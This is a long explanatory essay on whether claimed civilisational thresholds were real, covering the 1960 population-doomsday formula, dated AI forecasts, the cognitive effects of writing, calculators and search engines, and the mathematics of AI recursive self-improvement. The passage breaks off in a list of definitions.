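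The paper's subtitle made the forecast of infinite population conditional on growth continuing as it had for the previous two thousand years, which did not happen. The paper also made a bolder claim, that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations. This has held so far, and the food available per person has risen since 1960. In 1968, Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* wrongly forecast the opposite, that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s and 1980s whatever anyone did.

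### What a good fit proves

With only three adjustable constants, the formula fit nearly two thousand years of population history with a typical error of about 7%. This was a real finding about the past, because no exponential curve can match that history. The population took more than a thousand years to double after the time of Christ, but by the 1950s it was doubling in about forty years.

Even so, the 2026 date was not necessarily well supported. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers change the constants, and reports that a doomsday around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well. If we make that curve pass through 2.9 billion people in 1958, it gives 1.9 billion for 1900, while the original curve gives 1.5 billion. The actual population was about 1.65 billion, so neither is far off. But for 2020, the curve with the later doomsday gives under 6 billion and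 the original gives 27 billion.

Bystroff, in *Footprints to singularity*, fitted the population from the year 1000 to 1970 with another curve, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. This curve is finite on every date, so it has no doomsday. Curves that reach infinity in 2026, in 2100 or never can therefore fit the same history.

Von Foerster and his students were reassured that the estimate had improved over time. They calculated that, with the data of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. But these margins, like the 5.5 years, measure the scatter of the data around the curve and leave out the chance that population will stop following the curve. Run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, which should have been a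 warning. Birchenall similarly points out that somebody in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic, the age of the first farmers, would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

The paper specified a cause, a measurable quantity and a feedback strong enough to cause runaway growth, which is more than many people do when they announce a singularity today. But it wrongly assumed that the feedback would stay as strong at population sizes and living standards nobody had yet seen.

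### The same mathematics after 1960

Other researchers moved the date. In 2001 Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted related curves to population, economic output and stock-market indices, and placed the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted it as a change to a new kind of growth. In 2021 Bystroff instead expected the population to peak within ten years. The UN expects the peak in the mid-2080s, more than 50 years later than Bystroff did.

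A newer model of population growth uses a single parameter to switch between accelerating and slowing growth. Britské listy's *Nový matematický scénář připouští pád globální populace po roce 2064* (2026) reports that the present trend does not lead to a singularity in this model. The article's headline refers to a worst case in which the Earth can suddenly support only 2 billion people, and the population halves by 2064. The modellers offer this case as an illustration, but readers can easily mistake the year in the headline for a prediction.

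Geoffrey West, Luís Bettencourt and their colleagues found the same mathematics in cities. A city's wages, patents and other social products grow faster than its population N, approximately as N^β with β above 1. If people and wealth flow in at a rate proportional to this output, and we ignore upkeep, dN/dt = cN^β. This is von Foerster's equation with a different exponent. The time left before N becomes infinite is 1/((β − 1)g), where g is the present growth rate. With von Foerster's exponent of about 2 and his growth rate of 1.5%, this gives the 67 years from 1960 to 2026. With β = 1.15, a typical value for cities, and growth of 2% a year, it gives about 330 years. Small changes in β move the date by more than a century, since the same growth rate gives 500 years at β = 1.10 and 200 at β = 1.25.

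West argues that a major innovation can reset the clock, but that the resets have to come at ever shorter intervals. In *SAVE 2050*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) build on this argument. They suggest that runaway growth in cities, the rise of AI and the Earth's environmental tipping points could reinforce one another and reach a crisis in the same period. They call this joint timing plausible but not established. The year 2050 is the target for a forecasting platform they want to build, on which people and AI systems would register predictions with a date, a measure and a probability. They fit no curve and calculate no date, so 2050 is not a forecast in the sense that 2026 was.

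The platform would score long-range predictions at intervals instead of waiting until 2050, which would help with vague claims. But the joint-crisis hypothesis would need rewriting before anyone could register it, because Zhang and colleagues do not say what would have to happen, or by when, for it to be false.

### Dated forecasts of machine intelligence

Alan Turing made one of the earliest testable forecasts. In 1950 he expected that in about fifty years a computer would imitate a person so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. GPT-4.5 easily met that standard in Jones and Bergen's five-minute test in 2025, about 25 years later than Turing expected.

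In a 1957 lecture, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made four predictions for the next ten years. They said a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. None of this had happened by 1967. The first two predictions came true about thirty years late, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem about sixty years old, in 1996 and IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics still argue about the music, and the prediction about psychology remains false.

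Simon went further in 1965, writing that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. They were not by 1985, and in late 2026 no machine can do the whole job of a plumber or a nurse. Good wrote in the same year that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not appear within the twentieth century. His prediction also failed, but it was a milder miss because "more probably than not" allows for a substantial chance of being wrong.

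Vinge made two dated predictions in 1993. The first was that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. Nobody had created it by 2023, but the prediction is nearly untestable because a defender could say that the means existed and only the work remained. Vinge knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts always promise success in thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the 2030 limit is still four years away.

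Kurzweil has made enough forecasts to have a measurable success rate. In 1990 he correctly predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 2000. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to judge the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and they rated only about four in ten as true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's 2019 predictions, the volunteers rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and more than half as plainly false.

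Some of those failed predictions were only early. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers and lovers, which is a fair description of 2026 but not of 2019. Others are still wrong, such as his forecast that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. His best-known prediction, human-level AI by 2029, is still unresolved, as is his bet with Kapor. Overall, his record suggests that he often predicts the direction of change correctly but misjudges its speed.

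People have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat people at the board game Go. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked experienced forecasters what the best AI system would score on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. They expected about 13%, but the actual score was 50%.

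Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 forecasts of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. Many forecasters, whenever they wrote, put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts did not clearly differ from amateurs. Armstrong and Sotala also found that current forecasts looked much like those that had already failed. AI Impacts, a research group, later traced this similarity to an error in the data. The comparison would be biased even with correct data. A forecast from 1995 could have failed by 2012 only if its deadline was less than 17 years away, so a list of failed forecasts always contains too many short ones.

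Surveys by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues found that expert forecasts of human-level AI can change considerably in a year. In 2022, AI researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later, the estimate was 2047, 13 years earlier. The change may reflect real news, since ChatGPT appeared between the surveys, in which case the dates carry information that a constant forecast of "twenty years ahead" would not. But such a large change in one year also means the estimates are imprecise.

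### Thresholds that were real

Some people have predicted a threshold and then crossed it on schedule. In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago was building the first nuclear reactor from layers of graphite and uranium. When a neutron split a uranium atom, the atom released more neutrons, which could split other atoms. The reaction would sustain itself once each split led, on average, to one more, a gain of 1. As the pile grew, the group measured the neutrons and used the trend to predict which layer would take the gain past 1. On 2 December, with that layer in place, they pulled out the control rods and the reaction sustained itself. Fermi then put the rods back and the reaction stopped.

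The threshold was real and completely reversible. His group had advantages that no forecaster of civilisation has: a tested theory, a way to measure how close they were, and the ability to stop at any layer.

AI Impacts searched more widely for sudden jumps in technology. In 2020 Grace reported on 37 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The group measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record length of ships rises by 1 metre a year, a ship that beats the record by 50 metres is a jump of about 50 years. If a quantity grows by 2% a year, a sudden doubling is a jump of 35 years.

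They found ten events that each clearly delivered more than a century of progress, at the earlier rate, on some measure. These included the first pyramid, the transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons, and a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier materials. Nuclear weapons made the largest jump, equal to about 7,000 years of earlier progress in energy per kilogram of explosive. Five other events clearly delivered between ten and a hundred years of progress. Another 48 seemed to deliver at least ten years, but the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure.

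Jumps of a century do happen, but the count overstates how common they are. AI Impacts chose many of the trends because somebody had suggested that they contained a jump. The measure also favours slow trends, where a modest improvement can equal a century of progress. In a field that already improves quickly, as AI does, a jump of the same number of years requires a far bigger improvement. The group examined two AI trends, chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition, and found no jump of even ten years in either. In image recognition, AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that persuaded many researchers to switch to the method behind current AI, continued a fast trend.

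A jump need not last. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, failed within weeks, and messages went by ship again until 1866. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the same year as the first cable, was so much larger than earlier ships that shipbuilders took about four decades to surpass it. It was a commercial failure, and its owners sold it for scrap long before then. Both jumps were abrupt, and people could not have told from their size whether they would last.

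### How soon people noticed the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution is the strongest precedent for a real and lasting change in civilisation, but historians still disagree about when it began. Many choose the 1760s or the 1780s, when British mills adopted water-powered spinning machines and better steam engines. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, uses a statistical test to put the start at about 1700, but this date depends on the assumption that humanity first had to pass six improbable "hard steps".

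People who lived through the Industrial Revolution were slow to recognise it. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, a few years after Richard Arkwright opened his cotton mill at Cromford. Smith expected a country's growth to end once it had all the capital its land and position allowed. Thomas Malthus in 1798 and David Ricardo in 1817 thought that limited land would keep most people near subsistence. The historian E. A. Wrigley has argued that their theories ruled out the sustained growth that was starting around them.

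Economic growth in Britain was hard to notice at first. By common estimates, output per person grew by half a per cent a year or less before 1800. At that rate, incomes rise by about a tenth in twenty years, and a bad harvest or a war could easily hide the gain. Changes in manufacturing were easier to see. In 1814 the Scottish merchant Patrick Colquhoun wrote that he was astonished by the previous thirty years of progress in manufacturing, and a year later the mill owner Robert Owen described how factories were changing people's character.

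A French diplomat used the phrase "industrial revolution" in 1799, but it wasn't used as a name for the whole change until later, as the economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui did in 1837. In 1845 Friedrich Engels wrote that the revolution's historical importance was "only now beginning to be recognised". The term became common in English after Arnold Toynbee's lectures of 1881. If we count from the 1760s, some observers noticed the machines within fifty years, but a shared understanding of the change took about eighty.

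Most experts in 2026 doubt that a threshold has been crossed, but their doubts do not rule one out, because a similar panel in 1790 would probably have missed the Industrial Revolution. The precedent does not support the people announcing a singularity either, since recognizing such a change immediately would be new. Nobody in the 1790s could have pointed to a rise in living standards that settled the matter, whereas the historians who now call it a revolution can see the two centuries of growth that followed.

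### Which forecasts people remember

Any list of old forecasts is a biased sample. People repeat the spectacular failures because they are funny, and von Foerster's paper is remembered partly because it named a Friday the 13th. Few people mention a less dramatic forecast from 1958, in which UN demographers predicted a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000. They were wrong by about 2%, compared with 12% for von Foerster's doomsday formula.

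Remembering failed forecasts more often than successful ones can make forecasters seem much less accurate than they are. Suppose 300 of 1,000 forecasts come true, and people remember 5% of the successes and 20% of the failures. They will remember 15 successes and 140 failures, and conclude that forecasters are right about 10% of the time instead of 30%. Believers who collect only the successes will overestimate accuracy. Quotations also get distorted. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Critics still cite this as a blunder, although Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

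Armstrong's method avoids much of this, because he took the predictions, including dull ones, from a book written before anyone knew the outcome and had other people judge them. Nobody has done the same for claims that civilisation is about to cross a threshold. Without such a list, the failure of the 2026 doomsday is weak evidence of how often such claims come true.

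## Did writing, calculators and search engines change human thought for good?

People have also claimed that writing, pocket calculators and search engines permanently changed human thinking, usually without naming a date. Researchers later tested each claim on people who used the tool and people who did not.

### Plato's complaint and the literacy thesis

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invented writing and showed it to King Thamus. In Harold Fowler's 1914 translation, Thamus answers that writing "will produce forgetfulness", because people who rely on marks outside themselves will stop exercising their memory. He also expects readers to seem wise without being wise. Plato offered no evidence for either prediction, but both are clear enough to test. If Thamus was right, people who can store information elsewhere should remember less of it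 and overrate what they know.

In the twentieth century, several scholars argued that writing had instead made people better at reasoning. In *The Consequences of Literacy*, Goody and Watt (1963) described how societies without writing pass on their history in conversation and gradually drop whatever no longer matters. For example, around 1900, British officials wrote down a story told by the Gonja of northern Ghana, in which the founder of the Gonja state had seven sons, who each ruled one of its seven divisions. Sixty years later, two of the divisions had disappeared, and the founder in the story had five sons. Anyone with the old document can compare the two versions and ask which is true. Goody and Watt argued that once many ancient Greeks could read an alphabet, such comparisons helped them separate history from myth and develop formal logic.

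In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), the literary scholar Walter Ong wrote that without writing, the literate mind "would not and could not think as it does", even when the person is only speaking.

Ong's main psychological evidence came from Alexander Luria, who worked in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s, when the government was setting up collective farms and schools there. Luria told villagers that all bears in the snowy Far North are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the Far North, then asked what colour the bears there are. Farmers who could not read often declined to answer. One said he had seen a black bear and no others. When Luria showed them a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log and asked which did not belong, many of these farmers kept the log, because the tools were useless without wood. People with some schooling usually said the bears were white and grouped the three tools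 together. *Rethinking the Goody Myth* (Cole and Cole, 2006) quotes Luria's conclusion that as people master literacy and enter a new stage of social life, "major shifts occur in human mental activity".

Luria's comparison cannot show that reading caused the difference. The people who could read had also attended classes and worked on the new collective farms, where they had to plan together and discuss matters beyond their own village. And a farmer who won't describe bears he has never seen may be reasoning well from a different rule, that people should speak only about what they know.

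### Three scripts in one society

To separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling, the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole studied the Vai of north-western Liberia, some of whom had learned to read without going to school. The Vai invented their own script in the early nineteenth century, with about 200 characters that each stand for a syllable. In practice, only men learned it. *Unpackaging literacy* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports that a man could learn the script from a friend or relative in two weeks to two months, and that lessons usually ended when he could write a letter without mistakes. Many boys also learned to recite and copy the Qur'an in Arabic, mostly without understanding the language, and a smaller group learned English at government or mission schools. About 30% of the men could read at least one of the three scripts. Those who read only Vai lived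 in the same villages as men who could not read, and farmed in the same way.

Scribner and Cole (1978) report in *Literacy without Schooling* that they first gave more than 700 adults questionnaires and tests, including the kinds of sorting and reasoning tasks that had seemed to show the power of literacy elsewhere. People with more years of school did better, but men who read only the Vai script did no better than men who could not read. Cole and Cole mention one exception from the full results, in which readers of Vai or Arabic were better at sorting geometric figures in more than one way. Spinuzzi (2018), in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*, a review of Scribner and Cole's 1981 book, reports that when people sorted objects by category, as Luria had asked people to do, only those who had lived in a town had a consistent advantage.

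Scribner and Cole's next tests were about language itself. They asked people to define words, draw conclusions from syllogisms, and say what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. Vai readers did slightly better on some of these tasks, especially the grammar. But people who did well on one task were hardly more likely to do well on another, so there was no sign that reading had created a general awareness of language.

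Finally, Scribner and Cole stopped borrowing tests from American laboratories and watched what the Vai did with writing. Cole and Cole credit this partly to Goody's student Michael Smith, whose study of one town became *An Ethnography of Literacy in a Vai Town* (1978). Men used the script for letters, business accounts, and lists of who had given what at a funeral. Scribner and Cole then designed tasks that called for the same skills in a new setting:

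| Task | Practice it resembled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a board game to someone who cannot see it | Writing letters | English-school students did best, then Vai readers, Arabic readers and non-readers |
| Recall a list in order as it grows from 1 word to 16 | Memorising the Qur'an | Students did best, then Arabic readers, who beat Vai readers and non-readers |
| Understand a sentence spoken one syllable every two seconds | Reading Vai, which has no spaces between words | Experienced Vai readers did best |
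| Recall a story, or a list in any order | None in particular | Arabic readers had no advantage |

The differences closely matched what each group practised. Vai readers usually began by saying what sort of game it was, as Vai letter writers begin by saying what the letter is about. They lost their advantage over Arabic readers when the recorded sentences came in whole words instead of syllables. Arabic readers remembered more only when the task resembled their lessons. Some non-readers also scored highly on every task, so Scribner and Cole found no level of skill that people could reach only by learning to read.

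Later research suggests that literacy may have broader effects than earlier work found. *A Review about Functional Illiteracy* reports that people who cannot read score lower on tests of attention, perception and verbal fluency, though most of them also had less schooling. *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* separated literacy from schooling by including people who had taught themselves to read and people who had attended school without learning to. Literacy itself was associated with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. In India, *The association between multilingualism and cognitive function* found that older adults who could not read scored lower in every area tested, in a sample that averaged less than a year of schooling. But *Schooling, Local Knowledge and Working Memory*, a study of three hunter-gatherer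 societies, found that memory was less strongly linked to literacy than to schooling or numeracy.

The largest effect comes from *Literacy predicts performance on a second-order false-belief task*. Adults had to work out what one person believes about another person's belief, and differences in reading ability accounted for 49% of the variation in their scores. Reading didn't necessarily cause half of the skill, because the adults weren't randomly assigned to learn to read, and those who learned without much schooling may already have been quicker, more determined or better off than their neighbours.

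### Effects on a whole society

Goody answered Scribner and Cole in 1987. According to Cole and Cole, he objected that psychological experiments measure only the short-term effects of literacy on individuals, while its main effects build up in a society over a long time. Modern chemistry, for example, would be impossible without tables, journals and measurements recorded by earlier generations, even though learning the alphabet does not by itself make anyone a chemist.

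Scribner and Cole's own description of the Vai supports this objection. They called Vai literacy "severely restricted", and 78% of the Vai readers they interviewed had never exchanged letters with a stranger. People rarely read anything written for the public, and Scribner and Cole seldom found essays that argued for a position. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that learning to read is enough to change how a person reasons, but they don't show what centuries of libraries and universities might do.

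Scribner and Cole also pointed out that people may need writing to invent a way of thinking but not to pass it on. Even if the Greeks needed written texts to develop formal logic, a teacher today can explain a syllogism aloud to someone who can't read.

Cole and Cole think critics have misread Goody as saying that literacy changes any society it reaches. He and Watt had written from the start that its effects depended on social conditions. In 1968, after the anthropologist Kathleen Gough had shown that widespread literacy in India and China had not had the same effects as in Greece, Goody agreed that writing was a necessary but not sufficient cause. This weaker claim is more plausible but harder to test, unless someone says in advance which other conditions a society needs.

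The claim that people need writing to build an elaborate formal system could still turn out to be false. Around the fourth century BCE, the Indian scholar Pāṇini described Sanskrit in nearly 4,000 short, formal rules that refer to one another. The claim would be false if he composed them without writing, but scholars still disagree about whether he did.

### What reading does to the brain

*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, reports a brain-scanning study of the physical effects of literacy in 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. The volunteers saw written sentences, faces, houses and tools, and listened to speech. The better people could read, the more strongly writing activated a small area on the underside of the left half of the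 brain. Good readers also responded more strongly to other images and to the sounds of spoken language.

Most of these differences were also present in people who had learned to read as adults, so someone who misses school as a child can still develop the brain's response to writing as an adult.

Dehaene's group also found that in readers, the area that responded to writing responded slightly less to faces, so reading may have taken over some of the space. In 2019, Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues looked for the same reduction among readers and non-readers in India and did not find it, so it is uncertain whether learning to read displaces anything.

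A change in the brain may not be permanent. In 2004 Bogdan Draganski and colleagues scanned people before and after three months of learning to juggle. Some areas involved in seeing motion had grown, but after another three months without practice they had partly shrunk. Dehaene's group scanned each person at only one point in life, so it could not observe what happens when somebody gives up reading.

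Behaviour is better evidence of how long literacy lasts. Education planners used to fear that children who left school early would soon forget how to read. Daniel Wagner and colleagues tested this in Morocco in *The Myth of Literacy Relapse* (1989). Two years after leaving school at the end of fifth grade, pupils still read Arabic as well as before. Two years is a short time, and the pupils still saw shop signs and newspapers, but reading seems hard to lose in ordinary life. Fluent readers can't even stop themselves from reading, which is why they are slow to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in green.

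### Calculators

When cheap pocket calculators arrived in the 1970s, many parents and teachers feared that children would no longer learn arithmetic. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies of this question. Most compared classes that used calculators alongside normal lessons with classes that did not. On later tests without calculators, the pupils who had used them generally did as well as the others. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where prolonged use seemed to hold back average pupils. Children of that age are often still learning long multiplication and division, so a calculator may replace practice they need.

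In 2003, Aimee Ellington combined the results of 54 studies of calculator use in lessons. Pupils who had calculators in both lessons and tests improved at calculating and solving problems. When they had calculators in lessons but not in tests, the results were mixed, but she found no case in which using calculators had held back pupils' skills.

These results are evidence against a general decline in mathematical ability, but they come from schools that kept teaching arithmetic, and most of the experiments lasted no longer than a school year. We can't infer from them what would happen to a society that stopped teaching children to multiply, or to adults who haven't divided by hand for thirty years.

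Comparisons over longer periods are harder to interpret. Gerry Mulhern and Judith Wylie compared British psychology students from 1992 and 2002 on the same kinds of mathematical problem, and the later group did clearly worse. Calculators could have contributed, but British universities also admitted many more students in those years, and the school curriculum had changed.

People did lose some narrower skills. Engineers once multiplied with a slide rule, a ruler with a sliding middle section. The first scientific pocket calculator went on sale in 1972, and a few years later the leading American manufacturer of slide rules had stopped making them. Few engineers can use one now, though anyone with an old slide rule and its manual can learn the basics in an afternoon.

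### Search engines and memory

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner tested a modern version of Plato's complaint in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). Wegner had earlier argued that couples and colleagues divide the work of remembering, so that each knows some facts and whom to ask for the rest. The three researchers suspected that people had come to rely on computers in the same way.

In their first experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colours of printed words. After hard questions, they were slower to name the colours of words connected with computers, such as "Google". The researchers took the delay as a sign that people who don't know an answer immediately think of looking it up.

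In the next experiment, people typed 40 trivia statements, such as "An ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain," into a computer. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements later recalled more of them, whether or not anyone had asked them to remember. In the last experiment, the computer saved each statement in one of six folders. People remembered the right folder for about 49% of the statements, but recalled only 23% of the statements themselves.

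That comparison is slightly unfair, because someone who knew the names of all six folders could guess the right one a sixth of the time. After correcting for guessing, people knew the folder for about 39% of the statements, which is still well above 23%. A bigger limitation is that nobody in the memory experiments used a search engine. The experiments show what people do when they expect a computer to keep a file, but they don't measure what years of using Google do to memory.

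The colour-naming experiment has not replicated. In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, using larger samples. They found the original effect in thirteen, but not in this one. Guido Hesselmann also failed to find it in 2020. Neither attempt repeated the memory experiments, so headlines that treated the failure as disproving the "Google effect" were overstated.

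Julia Schooler and Benjamin Storm repeated the test of saved and erased information in 2021. People remembered saved information less well only if they had reason to trust the computer to keep it. This suggests that they were choosing where to put their effort and had not lost the ability to remember. Storm and Sean Stone had found in 2015 that people who saved one list of words before studying another remembered the second list better, again only when they could rely on the computer. A 2024 meta-analysis by Chen Gong and Yang Yang supports an overall link between heavy internet searching and weaker memory for what people look up. The effect was smaller in people who already knew more about the subject.

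The evidence for Plato's other prediction is about as good. In 2015 Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil had some people search the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works. These people then rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who had not searched rated theirs. They seem to have mistaken access to knowledge for knowledge of their own.

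An effect that depends on whether someone trusts a computer is easy to reverse, at least within an hour in a laboratory. These experiments can't show whether decades of looking things up would weaken memory more permanently, and short studies of AI use and skill have the same limitation.

### Relearning a skill and giving up a tool

People who have grown up with books and search engines can still train their memories. In 2017 Martin Dresler and colleagues taught people with ordinary memories to imagine placing each thing they wanted to remember at a point along a familiar route. Before training, they recalled fewer than 30 words from a list of 72. After practising for half an hour a day over about six weeks, they recalled around 60. Four months later, without further training, they still recalled over 20 more words than at the start. Greek and Roman speakers used the same method to memorise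 speeches, so two thousand years of relying on writing had not taken away the ability.

This doesn't mean that a modern society could give up writing. Suppose a pension office has records on 10 million people, and a trained person could memorize 1,000 of them. The office would need 10,000 people just to remember the records, and more to cover for illness and catch mistakes. It depends on writing because its work has grown far beyond what any number of people could easily manage from memory, not because its staff have become worse at remembering.

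A society can also lose writing altogether. The palaces of Mycenaean Greece kept their accounts in a script called Linear B, which only a few scribes could use. When the palaces fell, around 1200 BCE, the scribes' work disappeared, and the Greeks had no writing for about four centuries. They then adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, which was easier to learn and spread far more widely, but they still could not read their own old records. A Vai farmer could learn his people's script from a neighbour within two months, but no one was left to teach Linear B, and it remained unreadable until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

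## Has AI begun to improve itself fast enough to run away?

Of the claims called "singularity", only Good's intelligence explosion has an exact mathematical threshold. If AI systems help build better AI systems, progress may speed up for a while and settle at a new pace, or it may keep speeding up, depending on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Since the summer of 2026, outsiders have had some measurements of this effect from inside AI companies.

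### A single exponent

Let I stand for the capability of AI systems and a for a positive constant. The exponent p describes how strongly capability feeds its own growth:

dI/dt = aI^p

If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is greater than 1, I reaches infinity after a time

T = I(0)^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

The population formula of 1960 had a p of about 2. Suppose that capability starts at 1 and a is 0.1 a year, so growth starts at 10% a year for any value of p. Capability then becomes infinite after 20 years if p = 1.5, after 100 years if p = 1.1, and never if p = 1.

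| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 7.4 | 9.3 | infinite |
| 50 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 | – |
| 100 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite | – |

After ten years, the curve for p = 1, which never runs away, and the curve for p = 1.1, which eventually does, differ by less than 6%. With measurement errors of that size, nobody could tell them apart.

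Growth can also accelerate if investors pay for more chips and researchers every year. This raises a, so capability can grow faster than exponentially even if p is 1. Observing an acceleration is therefore not enough to show that AI caused it.

### Estimating the exponent from records

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose that companies estimate p from data they already keep. A company would record a capability index over time and plot how fast it is rising against the index itself, with both on logarithmic scales. The slope is p. If p stays at or below 1 and the supply of resources stays bounded, runaway growth is impossible. If p stays above 1 while no resource is running short, that is evidence for a runaway.

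Unfortunately, the slope depends on where the index has its zero. It equals

I·I″ / (I′)²

where I′ is the speed of growth and I″ is the rate at which that speed changes. For exponential growth the result is always 1. Now take the moment when an exponential index stands at 1, and add 1 to every score in the record. The speed and its rate of change are the same as before, but I is now 2, so the estimate is 2. Subtracting a half from every score would have made it 0.5. The machines are identical in all three cases.

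Population does not have this problem, because zero people means zero people. A capability score has no such natural starting point.

According to Proposition 1 of the paper, results about runaway growth still hold if one adds a constant to the index or multiplies it by a positive number. That is correct, because a quantity that grows to infinity still does so after either change. The paper then concludes that estimates of p do not depend on how one weights the benchmarks or rescales the individual scores, as long as the order of the scores stays the same. This does not follow, and the example above shows that even adding a constant changes the estimate.

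Jafari and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity with a standard scale that sets capability to zero at a chosen reference date. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the test fails at that date, and later estimates depend on which date they chose. For example, if the underlying quantity doubles every year, the formula gives 0.5 one year after the reference date. If they had set the reference date a year earlier, it would give 0.75 for the same machines on the same day.

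A logarithmic index causes even more trouble. If a score rises by the same number of points every year, I″ is zero and so is the estimate of p. Treating the points as exponents of a fixed base turns the same record into exponential growth, with p = 1.

Even with an agreed scale, the test can indicate feedback when the total is only a mixture of parts growing at different steady rates. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from company revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total grew at an increasing rate, although neither company had to accelerate. If two companies have equal revenue, and one is growing 3.5-fold a year and the other tenfold, the formula gives 1.09 for their combined revenue. Any sum of exponentials with different growth rates gives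 more than 1.

The estimate is also very sensitive to noise, because it depends on how quickly the rate of improvement changes. For example, yearly scores of 100, 110 and 121 give a p of about 1, but changing the middle score to 111 gives a p of about −1.

### Returns to research

Economists study the same threshold by asking how much progress a given amount of research produces. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from past data in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that if AI took over AI research, the feedback could outweigh the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find.

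Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing it needs to reach a given level of ability, and let R be research effort. A standard model of innovation has

dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The return to research, λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles, over the long run, for each doubling of effort.

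If people do the research and their number stays constant, growth slows whenever β is above zero. If AI instead does all of it, and more efficient software means proportionally more research from the same chips, then R is proportional to A and the equation becomes dA/dt = aA^(1+λ−β). This is the runaway equation with p = 1 + λ − β, so p exceeds 1 exactly when the return to research exceeds 1. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.4, the return is 1.25 and p is 1.1, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. With β at 0.6, the return is 0.83 and each doubling takes about 7% longer.

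This assumes that research needs only researchers. AI companies also need chips for experiments, and by one estimate OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research computing for experiments and the rest for final training runs. In a laboratory where labour and experiments are equally important, AI might multiply the labour by 100 while the number of chips stays the same. If clever planning can partly replace experiments, output might rise tenfold. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments (an elasticity of substitution of one half, in economists' terms), output would less than double, however much labour was added.

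Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested which case is closer to the truth by looking at how companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and computing. Their results were inconclusive. People who expect an explosion reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. But some algorithms improve results only on very large computers, so discovering more of them would achieve little until somebody built those computers.

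Energy also sets a limit. Jafari and colleagues start from Landauer's principle, which gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a one-gigawatt data centre could erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. They present such limits as sometimes sufficient to rule out a runaway, but their theorem also requires that the improvement gained from each unit of computing grow no faster than capability itself. The two sides disagree about whether this condition holds. A power cap means that a runaway would stop somewhere, but that point could be far beyond anything people have built.

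### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, separate several ideas that people often treat as one:

- **Feedback loop.** What a system produces today helps it to produce more tomorrow. Nearly every technology has this.
- **Automatability.** AI could do the research as well as people at the same cost, whether or not anyone lets it.
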